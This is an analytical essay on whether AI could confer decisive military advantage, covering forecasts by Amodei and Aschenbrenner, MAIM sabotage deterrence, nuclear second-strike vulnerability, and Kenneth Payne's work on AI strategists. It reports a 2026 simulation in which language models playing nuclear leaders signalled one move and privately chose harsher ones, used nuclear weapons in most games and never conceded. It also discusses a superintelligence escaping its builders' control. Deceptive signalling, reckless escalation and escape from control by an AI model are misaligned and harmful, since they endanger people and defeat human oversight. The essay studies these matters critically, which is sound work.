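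In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which they kept the upper hand. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) likened a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. In an essay of June 2026 he describes a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on strategy, drone production and weapons research, and suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted AI development to slow down but still thought that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replied that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates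 it, and asked why a small lead in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics.

Chinese writing about a "battlefield singularity" makes a different forecast. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025) quotes a 2016 passage and credits it to China's defence ministry, but the passage comes from an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Chen expected combat to speed up until "the human brain can no longer cope" and commanders had to leave most decisions to machines. People would mostly watch and occasionally step in. His forecast is about who makes the decisions, and it could come true even if both armies had equally good machines and neither gained an advantage. The American analyst Paul Scharre thought that AI-directed swarms across a whole battlefield were "likely decades away, if at all", though he was writing before the AI systems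 of 2026 existed.

### From automated research to better weapons

The forecast of decisive advantage depends on a series of steps, the first of which is automating AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI development done entirely by AI systems. AI now only assists human researchers, although Amodei reported in January 2026 that it wrote nearly all the code of some Anthropic engineers. The first country to fully automate AI research would gain a growing lead over the rest only if AI could choose and interpret experiments in addition to writing code, and if shortages of chips or electricity did not slow the research much.

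Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that one state could gain such a large lead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the first country to automate its AI research could still leave the other far behind. They add that, in most projections, this automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

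The size of the present gap depends on what is measured. Chhabra of Anthropic, speaking in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, put Chinese models six to nine months behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power. If AI does the research, more computing power means more researchers, so this advantage might grow when recursive self-improvement begins. But the leader also has to keep its work secret. Aschenbrenner himself warned that American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal a finished model and use it to start its own recursive self-improvement.

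The next step in the argument, from better AI to better weapons, requires AI to speed up physical work such as testing materials, flying prototypes and building factories. Aschenbrenner assumes that AI will solve robotics, after which robots will build more robots and the leading economy will grow by tens of percent a year. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how many obstacles could slow progress.

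In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. They contrasted Microsoft's aim of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might even slow science down, if accurate predictions keep researchers attached to wrong theories. The OpenAI group judged that the case for acceleration was getting stronger every day, but that nobody had a sound way to project it forward.

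Armed forces must then put the new weapons to use. Many of the officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed saw this as the main obstacle. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared the military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

### How many years of progress a lead is worth

A head start in AI gives a country a lead in weapons only if progress is fast. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of military research by *r*, and one country starts using it *L* years before its rival. By the time the rival starts, the leader has gained about (*r* − 1) × *L* extra years of progress, and the gap stays the same if both continue at the same speed.

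| Lead in AI | Research 10 times faster | Research 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 24.5 years |
| 3 years | 27 years | 147 years |

Aschenbrenner forecasts a century of progress in a decade, a speed-up of about ten times. At that rate, a three-year lead is worth 27 years of progress. This fits his comparison with the Gulf War, in which he puts the coalition's technical lead at 20 to 30 years. A six-month lead is worth less than five years, and armies often fight well with equipment five years older than the enemy's. The swordsmen and Marines in Amodei's comparison are about five centuries apart, which implies a speed-up of well over a hundred times.

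A lead of months could be decisive only if research went much faster than ten times the normal rate, if the leader kept accelerating while the rival made no progress, or if the AI needed no new hardware. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone.

Pruet and colleagues describe another abrupt gain, this one in planning. Some operations contain a trap that a planner can see only by looking, say, eight decisions ahead. If one side's software searches seven decisions ahead and the other's searches nine, the second side can set traps that the first cannot avoid, even though the difference in computing power is small. Both routes avoid the slow work of building factories, but they are also less likely to disarm a nuclear power.

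### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Even a state with excellent drones cannot impose its will on a nuclear power that can still destroy its cities. Nuclear states rely on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after being attacked. They hide some missiles in submarines, move others on trucks, and build command systems designed to survive an attack. To prevent retaliation, an attacker must destroy nearly every weapon before launch, stop the missiles that survive, or prevent anyone from giving or carrying out the order to fire.

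Submarines are probably the hardest target. Light and radio waves do not travel far in seawater, so navies mainly listen for submarines, and the best submarines make very little noise. Aschenbrenner expects better sensor networks and data analysis to find even the quietest. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "transparent ocean".

Pruet and colleagues describe one way AI could give one side a decisive advantage. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea, and researchers are already using AI to look for one. No one had confirmed a breakthrough by February 2026.

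The same paper shows why planners might worry well before that. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, each meant to serve for decades. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, detection science would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the twelfth submarine's first patrol, the science would already be fifty years ahead of what the navy expected that submarine to face at the end of its service.

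Better sensors alone would not be enough to disarm a rival. The attacker would have to spread them over whole oceans, track every submarine at once, and have weapons close enough to sink them all before any could fire. The rival would probably notice some of this and respond with decoys, quieter submarines or patrols close to its own coast.

Mobile launchers on land are easier to see, but they can drive away before a missile arrives, so an attacker would need to watch them almost continuously. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a disarming strike becomes feasible if AI makes large structures in space much cheaper and speeds up military research, because constellations of satellites could then track the launchers. Aschenbrenner also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a country, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them.

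Missile defence would have to deal with whatever was left. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reported intercepting 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the weapons were slow drones, and if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, a 99% defence would still have let three through. Aschenbrenner's better argument is that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

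The attacker does not need to be perfect at either stage, because a warhead must survive both to get through, and its chances of surviving each are multiplied. For a defender with 300 warheads, the table shows how many would get through on average and the chance that none would, assuming each warhead's survival is independent of the others'.

| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Warheads that get through | Chance that none do |
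|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 15 | almost zero |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even in the third row, the attacker has a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. The assumption of independence also makes the attacker's odds look better than they are, because warheads on a submarine survive or sink together. If the attacker missed one submarine with 50 warheads, five would get through a 90% defence. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so a leader would have to trust the calculation.

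An attacker might instead go after the people and machines that give the order to fire. Amodei suggests that powerful AI could manipulate the operators of nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. Blinding the satellites would help an attacker whose missiles had to arrive before the defender fired. But a government whose warning satellites suddenly failed might take the failure as the start of an attack. States have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders for that case.

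Amodei writes that these things may not be feasible and that the nuclear deterrent may still work, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. He also worries that a country could fall to AI surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes conflicting views from specialists on whether human-level AI would change the nuclear balance at all.

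This step has the least evidence of any in the forecast. It requires several separate breakthroughs, each deployed on a huge scale while the rival fails to adapt. Subnuclear dominance requires much less, but a state that had it could still be unable to dictate terms to Russia or China.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the forecast for the sake of argument and ask what would follow. They argue that a decisive military advantage would mainly require AI to cause an extremely rapid leap in military capability and to undermine nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, other states could keep up by running their own projects. They could also see the danger and stop the leader by force or coercion before it was ready.

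They argue that if both conditions hold, racing is dangerous in three ways, one of which is the risk of war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyber attacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Secrecy does not solve this. Rivals will keep pace by stealing from the project if their spies can get into it, and will have more reason to use force if they can't.

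The leading state might also lose control of its own system. Any AI able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower the army of the state that built it. The very fast progress that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would draw money and people away from that work. The system would also create a danger at home, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies and could probably carry out a coup. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that the United States could protect liberal democracy by winning the race.

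They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs are these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 each | state 0, rival 2 |
| **State races** | state 2, rival 0 | 1 each |

With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. This result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 11 instead of 2, each side would do better to race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because of the three dangers, so a government that believed it could control its AI and avoid a war would not accept their numbers.

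They also show how fear can push a state into racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% risk that China will build one if the United States does not. A government concerned only with national survival would build it. They think the two sides can avoid this race if each verifies that the other has no such project, which they consider practical because the project would need huge, recognisable facilities. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", since either side could gain so much by breaking out of it.

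Their argument works only against people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to give a large but limited advantage, as earlier weapons did, can still want to stay ahead.

### Sabotage and RAND's reply

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a crash American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, and want to base a stable arrangement on the threat of it. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to disable its project, for instance by hacking or bombing its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

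Three researchers at RAND, an American think tank that advises the government on defence, replied within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and feared that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress would attack too early. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project has been sabotaged.

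Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises a related problem with comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Strategists often assume that great powers will know how far their competitors have got, but with AI they may not.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also argued that any race to superintelligence carries a danger of mistaken attacks, with or without MAIM. Their answer on deterrence is less convincing. They say the threat is useful even if a determined rival carries on, because the rival must then spend money on protecting its data centres and will reveal its intentions. They may be right, but they are then hoping only to slow a bid for dominance rather than prevent it.

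RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see the danger in an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to make the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as hidden missiles made the Cold War more stable. In their view, this expectation can do harm even if it is false, because two governments that share it may fight over an advantage neither could have gained.

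### Why these writers distrust older military history

People who forecast a decisive advantage often use history to show what a technical lead can do. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War, Amodei uses the example of swordsmen, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The last comparison leaves out the thousands of local allies and the smallpox epidemic that also helped the Spanish.

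These writers disagree with Gray about whether the weaker side will have time to recover. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had fielded intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, progress was slow enough for each side to secure its ability to strike back, but the essay predicts that AI will make progress too fast for that.

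Pruet and colleagues argue that advanced AI might give one side a decisive advantage by automating research. Until now, scientific progress has needed large numbers of people, which limited its speed, made big projects expensive and helped rivals detect them. Automated research could remove all three limits. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the ability to keep producing new superweapons faster than anyone else matters more than any single one, because a rival that copied an earlier weapon would still be behind.

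If this is right, examples such as radio and tanks provide little evidence about AI, because people invented, built and copied them at human speed. But this objection to using history is only as strong as the forecast of rapid automated research. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably stay roughly level with the leader.

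## The view that AI ends a constant rooted in the human mind

Kenneth Payne also doubts that past wars are a good guide to wars fought with AI, though he accepts most of the case for continuity. In his view, strategy has kept the same basic logic since prehistory because the same kind of mind has always made the decisions, and AI is the first technology that could change this. His forecast of a break therefore depends on the continuity view being right about the past, and has little to do with the pace of research.

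### Two revolutions in strategy

Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts only two revolutions in the history of strategy. The first was a "cognitive explosion" some 100,000 years ago, which gave *Homo sapiens* language, self-reflection, empathy and a rich social life. For strategy, the most important result was theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. A commander needs it to guess where the enemy expects an attack, to set a trap, or to judge whether a threat will work. He thought the second, brought about by AI, was just beginning.

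Payne accepts that horses, gunpowder, rifles and tanks changed how people fought, but says they did not reduce the value of surprise or of concentrating force. He says much the same of nuclear weapons, because fallible people still had to decide whether to use them.

In his Oxford talk, however, Payne conceded that Lanchester's square law breaks down once human culture starts producing better weapons, because fighting power then depends on technology as well as on how many fighters a side can bring together. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since one aircraft can do as much damage as a thousand-bomber raid, although building the bomb takes a large effort.

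Given this concession, AI cannot be what ends the advantage of numbers, because technology had already weakened it. The remaining constant is the human decision-maker. Payne expects surprise and concentration to persist, with machines scouting, manoeuvring, deceiving and then massing force faster than people can. He thinks a slightly better algorithm might completely defeat a slightly worse one.

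So he predicts a discontinuity in who makes decisions, and probably another in relative power, but expects the principles of war to survive. He disagrees mainly with those who, like Strauss, expect human behaviour always to dominate the battlefield.

### How a machine might decide differently

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. As T. Greer explains in The Strategy Bridge, Payne uses it to reinterpret Clausewitz's claim that defence is stronger than attack. On this reading, soldiers fight harder to keep ground than to take it, and commanders take bigger risks to recover what they have lost. A machine without this bias would value a hill equally whether or not its side already held it.

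Payne concludes that AI should favour the attacker, partly for this reason and partly because fast machines could overwhelm a defence before it reacts. The psychological reason seems weaker, because much of a defender's advantage is physical, such as prepared positions and short supply lines, and would help a machine as much as a person.

Honour may matter even more than territory. Greer repeats one of Payne's examples, a memo in which an American official attributed 70% of the reason for escalating in Vietnam to avoiding humiliation. A machine that gave no weight to prestige might have advised the United States to leave. Payne sees a difficulty with this apparent improvement. People often find out what they want, and how badly, only after fighting begins. If a government is fighting for its prestige, a machine that ignores prestige is not pursuing that government's aims.

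Emotions also affect how people judge risk. Anger makes people more certain of their beliefs, while fear can make them cautious. Payne describes the leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as feeling their way forward in confusion and fear. Some American Cold War theorists tried to replace such feelings with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, but he thinks they failed. AI will make it possible to take emotion out of strategy, and he suspects this could be the technology's greatest risk.

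He expects most of the danger to come from machines that try to do what people want and get it wrong. An AI could act on what its leaders wanted when the war began, on what they want now, or on what it predicts they will want later, and each could imply different targets. Speed makes this worse, because an AI told to protect a government's credibility might escalate before anyone has time to decide that credibility is no longer worth protecting.

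### Tactical AI and AI that advises leaders

Most of these effects require machines to influence top-level decisions. Payne's *Strategy, Evolution, and War* has separate chapters on tactical AI, which he describes as arriving, and on artificial general intelligence that "does strategy". A tactical system flies an aircraft or hunts a submarine. In his Oxford talk, Payne gives the example of a retired US Air Force colonel, an experienced air-combat instructor, who repeatedly lost simulated dogfights to a computer program.

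Payne thinks competition will push people out of decisions to kill. He called the promise to keep a human "in the loop" on every such decision "inherently unsustainable". British forces fighting the Taliban could refer decisions to lawyers in London, but the delay could lose a battle against another state's autonomous weapons.

AI that advises leaders would work differently. He calls it an "oracle" that would test accepted wisdom, reject pet theories and look for an enemy's weak points without groupthink or wishful thinking. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he expected people to keep a role in strategy for the rest of his lifetime. Leaders have to work out what the enemy intends and how hard it will fight, and he thought machines were bad at this. He compared the likely arrangement to "centaur" chess, in which a human player tries out ideas on a computer before choosing a move.

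This makes his forecast milder than the word "revolution" suggests. He told the Carnegie Council that war would still involve emotion and chance, and that humans would still wage it against other humans. If machines fly the aircraft and people choose the wars, much of the psychology he describes will remain. He responds that tactical decisions add up, and that machines may soon decide how to combine many small fights into a campaign. He thought there had to be a level at which people take over, but he could not say where that level was.

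People's beliefs about AI could also change strategy. Payne recalled a war game at RAND that, as far as he knew, used no computers. Players had to imagine that both sides relied partly on autonomous systems and that neither was sure how much the other had delegated. They escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other had left more to its machines and would move first.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

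By 2026 language models could at least attempt the questions that Payne had reserved for people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, he reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

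The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals, fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival.

On each turn, a model first assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement. It then predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended move, called the signal, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both players acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. A player won by gaining enough territory, or by holding more of it when time ran out.

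Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the player whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table shows the games between different models.

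| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back while its opponents took territory in games without a deadline, but it became far more aggressive when there was one. In one race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", and won by launching one. Claude did well in the open-ended games by escalating steadily, but it lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2.

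These are small numbers. Even if deadlines had made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would have fallen in the deadline games about 3% of the time. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, several of which threatened the player's survival, so the time limit may not have caused the whole change. Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the likelier explanation.

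At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Most of these were limited strikes, and all-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing actions one and three steps below it. (Some of the paper's notes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war, but the main text attributes both cases to the accident rule.)

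No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the smallest of them a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model used any of these even when it was losing badly. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most peaceful action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

### Signals and deception

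Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals a little under three-quarters of the time, and Gemini's matched half the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's signals and actions matched 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, 70% of its actions were more severe than it had signaled. Its opponents could see its recent record but failed to adapt.

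GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in the open-ended games. It signalled restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could safely push it. That reputation helped it when a deadline came. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through, just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

*AI Arms and Influence* describes the mismatches between signals and actions as deception, and the models' private reasoning often supports this, since it includes plans to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs. But according to the paper's description of a turn, players saw each other's signals only on the following turn, along with the actions. If so, a false signal could affect only the player's reputation and could not mislead anyone about the move it accompanied. Another passage describes signals as a way of communicating within a turn, which would allow ordinary bluffing.

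### Where the models resembled human strategists

Much of the models' reasoning resembled that of Cold War strategists. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining, argued that a leader can gain by seeming slightly irrational. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with important thresholds. All three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as one, though they often crossed it.

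The models also made mistakes that the political scientist Robert Jervis had found in human leaders. GPT-5.2 repeatedly overestimated its opponents' restraint. When Claude went further than it had signaled, as it often did, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, apparently without considering that it might be deliberate.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No models told their opponents that they had escalated by mistake, although they were prompted to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Payne's earlier work lists it among the biases of human strategists, so it is awkward for his thesis that machines without an evolved brain made the same mistake.

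Other results fit human theory or history less well. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so threats usually failed to deter. Classical deterrence theory predicts that two sides will be more careful when each believes the other's threats. But two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, escalated quickly and finished their game in seven turns.

The models also seemed to lack the nuclear taboo, the strong aversion to using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. They discussed limited nuclear strikes mainly as tools, although GPT-5.2 tried to avoid cities. In the simulation, they never traded concessions as the two sides did in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba and the United States quietly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

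Payne suggests that AI models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also suggests that the taboo on using nuclear weapons may look strong because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it in the only 80 or so years that people have had them.

### What the game rewarded

The rules explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the player who chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger, so a concession could rarely help a player win. The models could see territory change hands, though not the numerical scores. The game also counted the outcome as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a player who launched alone could win outright.

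Another rule gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons early. Threats to destroy the enemy's cities carried less weight until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne added this rule to preserve the difference between threatening and acting, but it meant that a limited strike made later threats more effective.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini escalated to all-out war within four turns of receiving this advice. One state's leader was profiled as unpredictable and dramatic, so it is less surprising that models playing him wrote about the uses of unpredictability.

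Some of the support for strategic theory is circular for the same reason. Payne counts the concern the models expressed about closing windows of opportunity as evidence for power transition theory, which deals with rising and declining states. But Claude was repeating its instructions when it wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

Still, the rules cannot explain all of the models' behavior. All three played by the same rules, yet GPT-5.2 held back for long periods even when this was losing it the game. Its game against itself ran for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. Payne had every model play both states, and each kept its own style in both roles. It is also striking that no model made even a symbolic concession, since one near the bottom of the scale would have hurt its position little more than some of the mild actions that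 the models did take.

Twenty-one games in which nobody could die are poor evidence of how a government would use AI in a crisis. Payne says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He also expected newer versions to replace these three models soon, as they have. The more lasting lesson is that testing a model under only one set of conditions can mislead, since an evaluator who had seen only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have judged it almost too peaceful.

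### Whether models inherit human strategy

The simulation had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Max Lamparth and colleagues did make that comparison in 2024, when they put language models and national security experts through the same US-China crisis. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the difference in 2024 is weak evidence about current ones.

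A more basic objection is that the language models learned to reason about war largely from human writing, which includes a great deal of Cold War strategy. When Payne wrote his 2018 article, the famous example of machine strategy was AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo improved by playing huge numbers of games, and one of its moves led observers to say, "It's not a human move", according to *Robot Wars*, the opening chapter of Anthony King's book on military AI.

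Payne predicted a strategic intelligence that was "neither embodied nor encultured". Language models have no bodies, but they have clearly absorbed a lot of human culture. He now thinks their strategic abilities probably come from human language and strategic literature.

Loss aversion is a good test of how far he has had to revise his view. In 2018 he wrote that AI was not susceptible to it. The title of a paper he published in 2025 says that prospect theory, the standard psychological account of loss aversion, "emerges in large language models". Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 took bigger gambles when it was losing, as people do. This looks like loss aversion, but it could equally be calculation, because a player who is behind on the last turn of a winner-takes-all game loses nothing more by gambling.

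The models seem to have reproduced the arguments of human strategy and several of its errors, but much less of its restraint, possibly because books and articles convey the logic of escalation better than the fear of dying in a nuclear war. If that is right, AI's break with human strategy will be smaller than Payne first predicted, but it may be a dangerous one because it involves weaker restraint.

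The training that follows a model's initial training on human writing also matters. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was cautious because it was trained on human ratings of its answers, which would have rewarded it for sounding peaceful. He cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. In 2025 he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models make nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this hurt their results, and Anthropic's were more flexible. An army that switched from one company's model to another's might therefore get quite different advice about the same crisis.

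An AI strategist could still be much less like a human. A system that learned mainly by fighting millions of simulated wars against itself, much as AlphaGo learned Go by playing against itself, would be less likely to resemble people. The evidence from language models is only weak evidence about such a system.

### Whether commanders will keep the decisions

In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) argues that AI will not replace human commanders. He thinks armed forces will continue to use it as they do now, to process more data than people could. According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), he based the book on interviews with 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel. He rejects the popular phrase "human-machine teaming" because it treats the machine as equal to the people who use it.

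The wars of the early 2020s gave his view some support. *AI, Automation, and War*, a review of the book in India's World, reports his finding that algorithms helped with intelligence, planning and targeting in Ukraine and in Israeli operations, while people kept the final authority. These wars are better evidence of what armies do than any game between chatbots.

King overstates what Payne believes. In *Robot Wars* he summarises Payne as predicting an automated contest between computers instead of a "visceral struggle between peoples". Payne had told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that war would remain a violent and emotional human activity, and that people would keep a role in strategy for decades. The two agree more than King suggests about who will run wars in the near future. They differ more on how much it matters when machines shape people's choices.

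Final human authority can mean little in practice. Payne's example is an F-35 pilot who pulls the trigger but relies on software to combine the information about what to shoot at. King's own chapter describes a similar worry from James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy. Johnson thinks machines are badly suited to command, but he expects overwhelmed officers to defer to them anyway, until the machines become "de facto strategic actors".

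King's interviews cannot settle how far this will go, because they describe the systems armies had at the time. His case would be strongest if commanders kept overruling AI advice even after it became better than their own judgement. But if rivals gained an advantage by overruling it less, Payne's argument about competition would apply to decisions made in headquarters as well as in cockpits.

### Whose psychology

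Payne's account of the human mind may be too narrow. The Strategy Bridge asks whether his psychology of strategy is "really just the psychology of Western strategy". Greer points out that biases can differ between cultures, and cites research suggesting that optimism bias, one of Payne's main examples, appears differently in East Asian and Western populations. Researchers often cannot tell whether an experiment has found an innate trait or a product of centuries of culture.

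The objection is strongest against the specific biases. Theory of mind is much more likely to be shared by all humans, and Payne relies on it most to explain deception and surprise. But if attitudes to honour, risk and loss vary a lot between cultures, then different kinds of minds have always made strategy. AI would still be a bigger departure than any of these, but human psychology would be a less constant baseline for measuring the change.

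The 2026 simulation does not help distinguish the habits of people in general from those of particular cultures or of the machines, because American companies built all three models, Payne drew the two states from the Cold War, and he judged the results mainly against Western theories. Running the same crises with Chinese models, and with human players from several countries, would make these easier to tell apart.

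## What constant principles can and cannot predict

Payne expects surprise and concentration of force to go on working in wars run by machines, and nothing in Aschenbrenner's forecast requires them to stop. Much of the dispute therefore turns on one inference, from the claim that the principles of war have not changed to the claim that AI's effects will be gradual. Written out, it runs:

1. The principles of war have survived every change in weapons so far.
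2. They will survive advanced AI too.
3. So AI will shift military power only gradually.

Hardly anyone states this argument so directly, and Milley and Gray both allowed for large effects. But citing Salamis or the Maginot Line as a reason to expect modest effects from AI, as Strauss comes close to doing, requires something like it.

The principles don't show that AI's military effects will be gradual. They hold that being stronger at the chosen point is an advantage, but they don't cover how much stronger one side can become, or how quickly. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that AI will not make one side's forces far more effective than the other's before the other can catch up. The argument then works, but it depends almost entirely on that premise. The premise is about research, factories and spying, so knowing Napoleon's campaigns well doesn't help much in judging it.

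### One law, small and large effects

Lanchester's square law can show how much the missing premise matters. In this example, each side has 100 fighters, and only their effectiveness changes while the law stays the same. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) gives the general formula for the number of survivors on the winning side. If both sides start with *N* fighters and the winner's are *e* times as effective, the formula gives *N*√(1 − 1/*e*) survivors.

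The last column of the table accounts for luck by showing the chances of winning, calculated with an approximation from *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019). In this model, casualties occur one at a time, with odds that depend on each side's strength at that moment.

| Effectiveness of each fighter, relative to the enemy's | Survivors, without luck | Chance of winning, with luck |
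|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | about 10 | 52% |
| 1.1 | about 30 | 72% |
| 4 | about 87 | almost 100% |

Ignoring luck, at a ratio of 0.99 instead of 1.01, the same side loses everyone and the enemy has about 10 left. The winner therefore changes abruptly at parity, while the margin passes smoothly from 10 survivors on one side, through zero, to 10 on the other. The margin changes fastest near parity, where the first 1% of advantage adds ten survivors. A further 1% at a ratio of 4 adds about a seventh of one.

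So the same constant law is consistent with both a narrow win and a rout. Whether AI suddenly changes relative power depends on the ratio, which the law does not determine.

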